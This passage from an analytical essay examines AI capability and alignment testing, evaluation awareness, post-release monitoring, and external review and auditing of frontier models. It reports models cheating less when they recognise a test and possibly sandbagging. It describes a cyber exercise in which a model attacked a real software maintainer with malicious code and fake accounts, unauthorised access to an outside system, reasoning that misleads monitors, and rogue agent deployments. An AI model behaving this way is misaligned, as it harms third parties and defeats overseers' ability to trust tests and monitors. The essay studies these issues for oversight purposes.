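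Such trials also take too long to inform most releases, as Anthropic noted when it rewrote its policy. This trial ended on August 22, 2025, about two weeks after its participants gained access to GPT-5, but its results did not come out until February 18, 2026.

Exercises on paper are much faster than laboratory trials. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic gave teams 16 hours to work on a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria. According to passages thezvi quotes from the system card, 13 of the 16 participants thought they couldn't have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. These results are for a current model, but they are estimates of time saved, whereas the laboratory trial had a control group. None of the teams' plans scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so a developer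 still has to judge what the time saved would mean in a laboratory.

### Why a score is a lower bound

A model that completes a task can do it, but one that fails might succeed with better tools, better instructions or more attempts. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) therefore argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can establish lower bounds on a model's abilities but not upper bounds. Nobody has a principled way to tell whether testers have found everything a model can do.

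A reported score is sometimes far below what a model can do. In 2025, AI Lab Watch collected several examples. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 0.21 for the older Sonnet 3.6. METR had previously got Sonnet 3.6 to score 0.51 on the same tasks. Anthropic noted that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's, but the scores differed far more between testers than between models. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then about 0.72 when it recalculated the score to give the model several attempts.

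The largest jump was in cybersecurity. On a benchmark from Meta, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a common type of memory flaw. Barnett and Thiergart report that when other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% of the flaws in one attempt and 100% in several. AI Lab Watch accepts that the retested model wasn't dangerous, but says Meta was completely wrong to treat low scores as proof that the ability was absent.

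Whether to score a model on its first answer or on the best of several depends on the harm. Someone breaking into a computer can often try ten programs and see at once which one works. The first answer matters more for someone growing a virus, who may spend weeks following a wrong answer before discovering the mistake.

A developer can add a safety margin to its scores, as the EU's Code of Practice requires, but these retests differ too much to show how large it should be. Scores rose about 2.4-fold in METR's retest, nearly 5-fold when Google DeepMind counted more attempts, and 20-fold in the cybersecurity test.

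A model's test score also depends partly on how much computing the tester is willing to pay for. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well Claude Mythos Preview could attack simulated networks. According to AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), a summary of AISI's results, performance had not levelled off at 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. The score may therefore understate what the model could do to those networks. It may also overstate what the model could do to a well-defended company, because the simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts.

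To assess the risk of misuse by people, developers only need to be better than attackers at bringing out a model's abilities. They don't need to know the absolute limit of those abilities. Developers have some advantages, such as versions of the model that don't refuse and the option of training a model specifically for the dangerous task. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this approach could work in principle, though they thought it extremely likely that the evaluations of 2024 missed important abilities or routes to harm. The approach stops working if someone steals the model's weights or the developer publishes them, because attackers can then do everything the testers could. It also doesn't cover a misaligned model that acts by itself and uses abilities no tester has found. If skilled testers fail to bring out an ability, that is still evidence that the model lacks it, but a developer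 can't treat the testers' highest score as the model's limit.

### Test prompts and real requests

Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. Kaur used two measures of similarity, one based on shared words and one based on a neural network's representation of meaning. Prompts within the benchmarks had an average similarity of 0.18 on the first measure and 0.19 on the second. The figures for benchmark prompts compared with real queries were less than a third as high, at 0.057 and 0.055. On a separate measure of distance, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries, so running both doesn't give a developer a good picture of normal use.

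This finding is less damaging than it may appear, because the real queries came from ordinary users, most of whom want help with things like homework or code. A benchmark of harmful requests should look different from those queries, and it might still closely resemble what attackers send. Nobody outside the companies can check, because there is no large public collection of real attacks. Kaur considers building one more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks. Similar wording is also only a rough guide to whether a model will respond in the same way.

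There is better evidence that small changes to a request can matter. Models have answered requests they would normally refuse when researchers put the requests in the past tense, translated them, encoded them or presented them as role-play. Kaur therefore recommends that developers report how consistently a model refuses different versions of the same request, and how much more often it fails against new types of attack than against known ones.

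The tested system can also differ from the one that users get. Anthropic tested how Claude Opus 5.5 behaves when it works by itself on a computer, but left out the extra safeguards used in production. METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the version Anthropic released. Both differences probably made the released systems look more dangerous than they were, which is the safer error. Testing with stricter safeguards than customers have would make a system look safer than it is.

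### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A test provides weaker evidence if this awareness changes how the model behaves. Developers can look for it in the model's written reasoning or, with interpretability tools, in its internal activity.

Anthropic now reports such measurements in its system cards. In the tests for Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge then scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that level, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The post's main complaint is that Anthropic gives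 almost no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or even whether it got better or worse.

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the strength of the evidence from testing depends on how often it does so. Suppose a model would misbehave in 5% of real situations but always behaves well when it recognises a test. If it recognised none of 100 independent tests, it would have only a 0.6% chance of passing them all. If it recognised a random 43% of them, the chance would be 5.5%, so passing them all would still be fairly strong evidence of safety. If it recognised 95%, the chance would be 78%, and passing them all would be very weak evidence.

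Models are more likely to recognise some tests than others. Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was in a test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests, Anthropic found. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that this happened much more often in scenarios about resisting shutdown or working with a lot of autonomy. An average can therefore understate how often it happens in the tests that matter most for loss of control.

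*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which models attempted a task designed to tempt them to cheat, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of attempts to 7%. It made little difference to Fable 5.1, released about two months earlier, which cheated in 57% of attempts without the line and 53% with it. peralice calls the result very tentative because the experiment took only a couple of days and the comparison covers a single task. But if Fable 5.2 reacts similarly when it works out for itself that it is being tested, a developer could underestimate its cheating by a factor of about five.

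A model's awareness that it is being tested can also distort its scores for ability. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a test of web research and decrypted the answers, which makes a model look better at research than it is. A model could also do badly on purpose, which is called sandbagging. Anthropic's 2026 risk report discusses the possibility that a model underperforms on tests of dangerous abilities to improve its chances of release or to face less monitoring, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

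Testers are trying to make their scenarios harder to recognise as tests. Anthropic bases some of its scenarios on real internal transcripts. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, developed a test set-up whose transcripts models couldn't reliably tell apart from those of real use. More realism should help, but AISI points out that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when it is confident of success. Such a model could behave well even in a completely realistic test because it didn't see a good enough opportunity.

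### An attack on a real person during a test

In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise that involved retrieving protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the model's cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who runs the project into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

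During the attack, Mythos 5 described its targets as "personas", characters in the exercise. One fairly reassuring explanation is that the model attacked because it believed nobody was real and would have stopped if it had known better. If so, its behaviour in the test would be weak evidence of how it treats people it knows to be real.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation at AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Models working on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary of it. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let the model continue in a simulation with no internet access. They also asked the model directly whether an attack would harm a real person.

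After about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that attacking would be harmful and out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it still attacked in every sample, even after 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 samples. Five of the six other models in this experiment also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models.

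A mistaken belief therefore can't fully explain the attacks. The result also weakens any safety test that works by asking a model what is right or what it would do, because Mythos 5 could give the correct answer about an attack and then carry it out.

The researchers ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges to find out how common the behaviour was. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and examined the explanations in the models' reasoning when they refrained.

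| Model | Tried to deliver an attack | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

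The percentages alone would be misleading. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored 0%, but GPT-5.5 did not attack mainly because it met or predicted obstacles, so it might attack if attacking were easier. Opus 4.8 often reached its text limit before finishing, so its 8% may be too low.

Anthropic's newer models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that the exercise was a test of their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the drop in attacks is due to better alignment and how much to better recognition of tests.

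A model that treats a scenario as a possible alignment test can look better than it is, but the error could go the other way for GPT-6 Astra, which wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. A model that treats everything as simulated may act more recklessly than it would in real use, in which case the 32% is too high.

The researchers recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model says its surroundings are simulated. Some models also say this in real use, and Mythos 5 said it about a real person. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model has recognised a test, because recognising the test may be why it behaved well.

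### Evidence from after release

Many of these problems get smaller once a model is in use, because real users send real requests and some of them work much harder than any tester to bring out its abilities. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that control should therefore rest less on tests before release and more on staged release, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation. Monitoring also eases the shortage of trials, because a service with 10 million relevant requests a day takes about 43 minutes to handle the 300,000 needed to catch a one-in-100,000 failure.

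In a staged release, the developer admits a few users first and widens access if nothing goes wrong. Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview only to cybersecurity firms so that they could fix flaws in important software. According to thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, wider access was to depend on how that went. Staged release limits the damage from a mistake and gives defenders a head start. But the evidence it provides has the same weakness as an unrepresentative benchmark, because vetted security firms are unlikely to use a model as criminals would. A first stage without incidents is therefore better evidence about accidents and unprompted misbehaviour than about misuse.

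Monitoring also works only if someone notices the harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to an outside system in January 2026. The review that uncovered Anthropic's three other incidents missed this one, and the company found it only in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, so very wide searches are possible. But Anthropic took seven months to find an incident in its own test records, which should be easier to search than customers' private conversations. A model's false reasoning can also mislead an automated monitor. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's after-the-fact monitor probably wouldn't have flagged Mythos 5 in a similar incident at the company, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified.

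Monitoring after release is most useful for harms that are frequent, visible and reversible. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice or a new jailbreak works on it, the company can find the pattern and fix it, though some people will already have been hurt. Monitoring comes too late for harm that happens before release, as when OpenAI's unreleased model broke into outside systems in July. It is also little help once someone has stolen or downloaded a model's weights, because the developer can no longer withdraw the model or see how people use it.

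Once a user has instructions for making a weapon, the company can't take them back, and a single success could kill many people. But making a weapon takes time, which gives the company a chance to intervene. The beginners in the laboratory trial sent the models an average of 23 prompts a day for eight weeks, and most of them still didn't finish. The company would have many chances to notice an attacker who depended that heavily on a monitored model, but an expert who needed only one missing step might ask just one question.

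## Can outside reviewers certify a model without an agreed standard?

A developer that tests its own model also decides how hard to test it, what the results mean and whether to release it. Outside reviewers can take over part of this work. Some test the model, some check the developer's argument about its risks, and others gather evidence and assess the risks themselves.

A tester could certify that a model passed a particular test if someone had set a pass mark. A reviewer of the developer's argument could certify that the evidence supports the conclusion, but would need a rule for how much support is enough. An independent assessor could certify that the risk is acceptable only if someone with authority had decided how much risk to accept.

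### Government testing before release

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models before release under agreements with their developers. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, having already worked with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers often give it versions with reduced safeguards. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, which few private reviewers could offer.

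The announcement describes the results as shared information, "voluntary product improvements" and a better understanding of AI within government. It doesn't mention a pass mark or a power to block a release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) refers to reports that the Trump administration was considering clearance of new models before release, which would go much further.

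Voluntary testing can still improve a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal by researchers from more than 20 organisations, reports that CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute found safety problems that developers fixed before release. The fixes made those models safer but didn't show that the remaining risk was acceptable.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

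Between October 2025 and May 2026, METR published reviews of three risk assessments in which Anthropic argued that the danger from its models was very low. For each main claim, METR judged whether Anthropic had presented enough information, whether the reasoning was sound, and whether METR agreed. In all three reviews, METR found no "critical" problems, meaning problems serious enough to make it significantly disagree with the main conclusion.

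The first assessment concerned sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, meaning harmful acts by a misaligned model that contribute to a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers saw the unredacted report, an internal critique of it and sample data from alignment tests. They also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. They managed only one interview to check the answers, with an employee who hadn't seen them, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

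The list exposed a mistake. Anthropic had answered that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Such pressure matters because it might teach a model to leave its bad intentions out of its written reasoning while still acting on them.

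METR agreed that the sabotage risk was very low but disputed Anthropic's argument that a model with hidden aims would probably have revealed them in its reasoning. It also thought that the model's awareness of being evaluated might have affected the alignment tests more than Anthropic claimed. An earlier version of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. After both sides made revisions, three significant and nine minor issues remained.

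The next review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), covered the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR the five passages it had redacted from the public version of the report and answered more than two dozen questions. METR accepted that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It was uncertain about the supporting claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. METR had seen Opus 4.6 cheat in more than 10% of runs on one set of long software tasks, and suspected that the model might have other undetected faults.

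METR also complained that Anthropic never said, even roughly, how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would count against its claim that the model had no dangerous goals. METR classed this as a minor issue, but saying so would have supplied part of a standard for how much evidence is enough. Anthropic's revisions led METR to drop two significant issues and six minor ones. One of the eight was a request for testable claims about the abilities that sabotage would require.

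### A survey of 16 employees

In May, METR reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on whether AI could automate research and development. Opus 4.6 had passed most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 of its own staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists several flaws in a survey about the model. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so a respondent who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45%. Respondents were also told that Anthropic would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached a higher danger level, and one heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to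 see". METR thought such wording could push answers downwards.

Five of the 16 nonetheless gave a higher answer: three called replacement likely, and two called it already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to believe that Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

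In its review of the original report, METR (2026) wrote that it "would likely disagree" with Anthropic's conclusion if it had to rely on the report's evidence alone. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on its own evaluations, which showed the model's limits, and on the lack of credible reports that Opus 4.6 was automating a key field. In an updated review, METR assumed that Anthropic would correct its account of the survey. The correction would remove one significant issue and one minor one, but METR still found the evidence inadequate.

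### When the conclusion is right but the argument is weak

METR wasn't contradicting itself, because a conclusion can be true even when the argument for it is bad. But its agreement in May was its own judgement, based on more evidence than Anthropic had presented, so anyone who learned only that METR agreed would give the staff survey too much credit.

Some of the extra evidence also existed only because Anthropic had already released the model. METR wrote in March that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not been in public use for weeks without a major incident. By May it could point to months of use. Anthropic had no such record when it decided to release the model, so METR's agreement is good evidence that the risk was very low, but weaker evidence that Anthropic knew enough at the time.

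If Anthropic reused the survey with the same answer choices for its next model, it could get the same reassuring result even if that model were much more dangerous, and there would be no public record to check the result against. METR could have withheld its agreement until Anthropic supplied a better argument, but readers would then have thought METR was more worried about Opus 4.6 than it was. METR instead graded the reasoning and the conclusion separately, so readers learned what it thought of each.

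### An independent assessment of four companies

In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, METR assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally, rather than only reviewing a company's argument. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw written reasoning. METR also received private information about how the companies used and monitored AI and how quickly their models were improving.

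METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which parts of their non-public information METR could publish, but had no right to approve the public report. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. METR promised to disclose redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. According to METR, no undisclosed redaction was important to those conclusions, though companies removed some interesting supporting details.

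METR's conclusion describes what AI agents could do and doesn't give any company a pass or a fail. METR assessed whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It found that they plausibly could have started a small one but couldn't have made it highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that agents couldn't have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

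This is more informative than "very low" because it describes what the agents could and couldn't do. But it doesn't establish whether a company should tolerate even a small rogue deployment. METR also avoided inviting obvious comparisons between the companies, so readers can't easily tell whose agents were the most worrying.

The assessment didn't depend on a release date either. For misalignment risks, METR considers regular assessments of a whole company much more promising than reports on single models at launch, which can miss risks from models the company uses only internally.

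### What an auditor compares

A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against accounting rules. Deciding whether an error matters may take judgement, but the auditor can say which rule the company broke. Brundage and colleagues describe AI auditing similarly, as verifying a developer's claims and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. But they acknowledge that no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed criteria exist for the most advanced AI.

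An auditor can check facts without an agreed standard, for example by repeating a company's tests or confirming that the right committee approved a release. But it can't confirm that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" risk, as OpenAI's framework requires, without deciding for itself what "sufficiently" means. Its conclusion is then an informed opinion, and the weight it deserves depends on what the auditor saw, how independent it was and how reliable its past judgements have been.

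Limited access constrains even well-informed reviewers. In 2025, Anthropic gave METR estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, after adjusting for better methods. The estimates helped METR judge how large a jump in ability to expect, but METR couldn't directly verify them.

### Who pays, who publishes and who can stop a release

METR relies on donors, but it also needs expensive access to the models it examines. OpenAI provided about $400,000 in free credits when METR investigated the company's Hugging Face incident, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). METR used a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. Free credits aren't a fee, but a reviewer that can't work without them depends on the company's goodwill.

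Fees would create a stronger conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues want auditors' pay not to depend on their findings, but warn that an auditor might still soften its findings to keep a client. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees is commonly considered a threat to the firm's independence. A firm that specialises in frontier AI could easily exceed that threshold because it has so few possible clients. The group wants progress by the end of 2026 towards paying auditors in ways that don't make them depend directly on the companies they audit.

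A reviewer also needs to be able to publish. In its March and May 2026 reviews, METR disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic didn't use the veto, and the only redaction reworded one minor issue in the March review to protect confidential information. METR was free throughout to say publicly that it was reviewing the reports, so people would have noticed if a review had never appeared.

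The four-company assessment removed the veto, but a company could still leave without anyone outside knowing if it had not yet approved the use of its private information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR admits that its need for good relationships with the companies affected the project. It needed a fairly strong reason to object to a redaction, and it left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't particularly relevant to its assessment.

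METR reviewed Opus 4.6 after the model was already public, so it couldn't have stopped the release. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi points out that Anthropic's policy promises only to "work towards a practice of" seeking outside review. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of a risk report, but thezvi notes that it had not done so for the August 2026 report.

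### What evaluation reports leave out about evaluators

To weigh an opinion, readers need to know something about the people who gave it. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside evaluators. It scored how fully each report described several aspects of the evaluation, with 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a comprehensive account.

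The average score was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, 1.15 for how they tested it and only 0.35 for access and resources. It was 0.15 for integrity, which covers how the evaluators were chosen, who paid them and what conflicts of interest they had. Only three of the 20 reports gave any information on integrity, mostly about people hired to provide human comparison scores. Twelve reports described the evaluators' expertise, but only three described their background. None of the reports specified which changes to the model would make the results obsolete.

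The scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the testing. A report that explained why nobody had reviewed it would get full marks for that item. The scale is coarse and the sample is small, and newer reports may do better. METR's 2026 reviews, for instance, describe their access and Anthropic's veto in detail.

Staufer and colleagues propose that evaluators publish the missing information in an "audit card", either separately or as part of a system card. Several of the 10 experts they interviewed said that people currently judge evaluators informally, by their reputation and past work. Audit cards would give readers more information for judging an evaluator, especially a new one.

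### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. The costs they give are their own estimates and are very uncertain.

| Level | Time | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited | Weeks to a few months | One system and some internal information about it | Gaps between documents and practice, hidden systems, deliberate deception | $300,000–$600,000 |
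| AAL-2: moderate | Months | More of the models' inner workings, decision records, staff across the company | Problems in areas they didn't sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3: high | Several years | All models, processes and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception, tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4: very high | Continuous | Everything, with tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Entirely new ways to evade checks | Several million dollars a year |

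The group recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It counts METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. At that level, auditors mostly trust what the company tells them, and the result wouldn't count as an audit in some other fields. In January 2026, the group considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

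An assurance level describes how sure the auditor is of a finding, not how safe the model is. An AAL-4 audit could establish almost beyond doubt that a company had followed its own policy, even if the policy allowed unacceptable risks. Brundage and colleagues recognise this and write that auditing needs meaningful standards that companies have strong reasons to meet. They also want auditors to set their questions, measures and criteria for success before they know the results.

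Some members of the group work for organisations that might gain business from more auditing, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. Miles Brundage's own institute, AVERI, describes itself as a think tank and isn't seeking audit clients. But Fortune (2026) reports that its funders include the AI Underwriting Company, which has proposed an insurance standard that takes account of audits. These interests don't make the proposal wrong, but they are the kind an audit card would disclose.

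### Towards accredited auditors

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law requires that auditors have suitable experience and get access to all the material they need (DLA Piper, 2026). Most of the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audit requirement has a separate date (Wilson Sonsini, 2026).

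Illinois auditors will compare the facts with a framework the developer wrote. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) describes the audits as confirming that companies comply with their own standards. If a framework says a committee must review every release, the auditor can check the committee's records. A vaguer promise, such as "appropriate" safeguards, gives the auditor much less to check.

California has started to regulate outside reviewers. CIO Dive reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills in September. One covers how third-party organisations can verify that AI systems comply with state law, and the other creates a register of AI auditors. The state must begin certifying verification organisations by January 2028. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would have the government license similar organisations, and a New York State Senate bill would have a state office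 accredit verifiers.

Accreditation can establish who is allowed to certify a model, and a regulator can withdraw it from careless auditors. But California's frontier AI law sets no minimum level of safety, and accreditation doesn't supply one.

### Could repeated reviews create a standard?

Courts in some countries have defined reasonable care case by case, and reviewers might do the same for AI. Brundage and colleagues think that early norms can act as "soft law" and influence later regulation. They also expect auditors who work with several companies to compare them and spread good practice.

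METR's reviews have begun to set such precedents. It judged Anthropic's redactions by the same four criteria in October and March, including whether they fairly balanced the company's interests with the public's. It criticised the staff survey in March, then recommended specific improvements in May, such as more respondents, neutral wording and an answer option for probabilities below 1%. Another developer that relied on a similar survey would now have to explain why METR's objections didn't apply. By August, Anthropic's risk report contained figures on research acceleration that METR could recalculate, though METR's criticism may not have been the reason.

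Later reviewers need to know the facts behind each verdict to learn from precedents, and METR can't publish Anthropic's answers to its list of assumptions. They also need some rejections, because approvals show that certain evidence was enough when combined with whatever else the reviewer knew, but not what amount would have been insufficient. METR's statement that it would likely have disagreed if it had relied only on the report's evidence is the closest to a rejection, and it may be the most useful precedent so far.

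Reviews can also lend authority to a standard that nobody has defined. In finance, many people think a clean audit guarantees no fraud, although auditors promise much less. AI companies could benefit from a similar misunderstanding if people treat "METR agrees" as a pass. METR does not give a probability for "very low" risk in its reviews, so another reviewer could endorse the same words while accepting ten times the risk. If companies can also choose their reviewers and block unfavourable reviews, the published reviews will make models look safer than they are.

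METR limits this danger by publishing its objections alongside its verdicts and disclosing its own constraints. Its precedents would have more authority if companies could not veto a review or quietly withdraw from one. METR tentatively planned another assessment like the four-company one for late 2026. If it uses the same categories again, readers can see whether rogue deployments have become harder to stop, even though no one has yet decided what level of difficulty would be unacceptable.

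## Do the reports change decisions or only justify them?

A release report could be useful without certifying anything, as long as the testing behind it affects what the developer does. If a bad result leads a company to delay or repair a model, the testing has made people safer, even without a defined pass mark. But a company that had already decided to release the model could publish much the same report. Developers usually publish these reports only for models they have approved, so the public would see almost only approvals whether a company's tests blocked half of its models or none.

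### Procedures kept for appearance

Sociologists have long studied organisations whose official procedures have little to do with their work. Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations adopt many formal offices, policies and procedures because society expects them, not only because they help coordinate work. A research department or a safety programme makes a company look modern and responsible. That legitimacy attracts money and helps the company survive, whether or not either achieves anything.

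The expected procedures can conflict with what the work requires, and close inspection would reveal the conflict. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations therefore separate the procedures from the work, which they called decoupling. Managers keep goals vague, count activities instead of results, and treat inspection as a formality. Hospitals, for example, may track treatments but not cures. Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling mostly where outsiders can't easily judge the product. A car is much easier to judge than what a school has taught, or how likely an AI model is to contribute to a rare catastrophe.

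Meyer and Rowan's theory fits AI developers only partly. It predicts vague goals, such as a promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk. But it also predicts that organisations will avoid inspection, whereas Anthropic has published hundreds of pages of results, some of them unflattering, and shown METR confidential material. Ceremony also does not imply bad faith. Meyer and Rowan called the confidence it produces "in no way fraudulent", because people who publicly commit themselves to a procedure also commit to making things work behind the scenes.

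In *The Audit Society*, Power (1999) attributes the growth of auditing in Britain and North America since the early 1980s to political demands for accountability. Auditing spread from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment. Power calls audits "rituals of verification", partly because auditors often check an organisation's control systems rather than the work itself. An AI auditor could similarly confirm that the right committee approved a model without checking whether the approval was justified.

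The closest parallel comes from workplace safety. Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, distinguish activities meant to manage safety from the prevention of injury. Prevention is extremely hard to measure, so organisations point to the activities instead. Rae and Provan consider these activities primarily a performance, though one that may also prevent injuries. They also think companies may need the performance, because a company that couldn't convince others it was doing enough about safety would have to stop its main business.

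*Smoke Screen Safety*, a blog post critical of the paper, lists the paper's four kinds of safety work: affirming that safety matters, proving it to outsiders, following rules, and physically changing the workplace. The post objects that none of these is about helping people tackle risk. Still, the list distinguishes an AI developer's release report, which mainly proves safety to outsiders, from a better filter or a more secure test environment, which changes the workplace.

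In *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019) found that safety professionals concentrated on the first three kinds and struggled to make physical changes. They often couldn't say what a task was meant to achieve, and line managers' objectives took priority over their advice. AI safety teams may have more influence, since they also build safeguards and help train models, but we should still ask what decision each test in a release report was meant to inform.

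### Following a policy that may not work

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish two ways procedures can become symbolic. In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation has a policy but doesn't follow it. In means–ends decoupling, it follows the policy, but doing so doesn't serve the policy's aim. They argue that means–ends decoupling has become more common and more consequential, because outside pressure increasingly makes organisations follow their own policies.

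AI developers have sometimes failed to follow their policies, which is called policy–practice decoupling. Anthropic admitted, for instance, that in one domain it hadn't designed its tests to establish the safety buffer its first policy required. But release reports better fit means–ends decoupling, where a company follows its policy but may not achieve the policy's purpose. Companies visibly run the tests, convene the committees and publish the results, and the main doubt is whether a company that does all this perfectly will release only safe models. Vague frameworks also make policy–practice decoupling hard to detect, since almost any set of safeguards could count as "sufficient".

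When organisations monitor activities without knowing whether those activities work, Bromley and Powell expect them to become more complex internally, reform themselves constantly, and often divert resources from their main goals. Release reports have grown, and Anthropic went from the first version of its policy to version 3.4 in less than three years. It is harder to tell whether the reports take resources away from making models safer, because the same tests can serve both the reports and the safety work.

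Stricter rules wouldn't necessarily help. *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?* (Haack and Schoeneborn, 2014) discusses an argument that sustainability standards trade off compliance against achievement. Uniform rules make it easier to check whether companies comply, but they may not suit local conditions. Anthropic made a similar point when it dropped its fixed tests, which it thought could miss new risks.

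### How to tell whether testing matters

Outsiders can't see a company's motives, but they can look for evidence that its tests influence its decisions. Five questions help.

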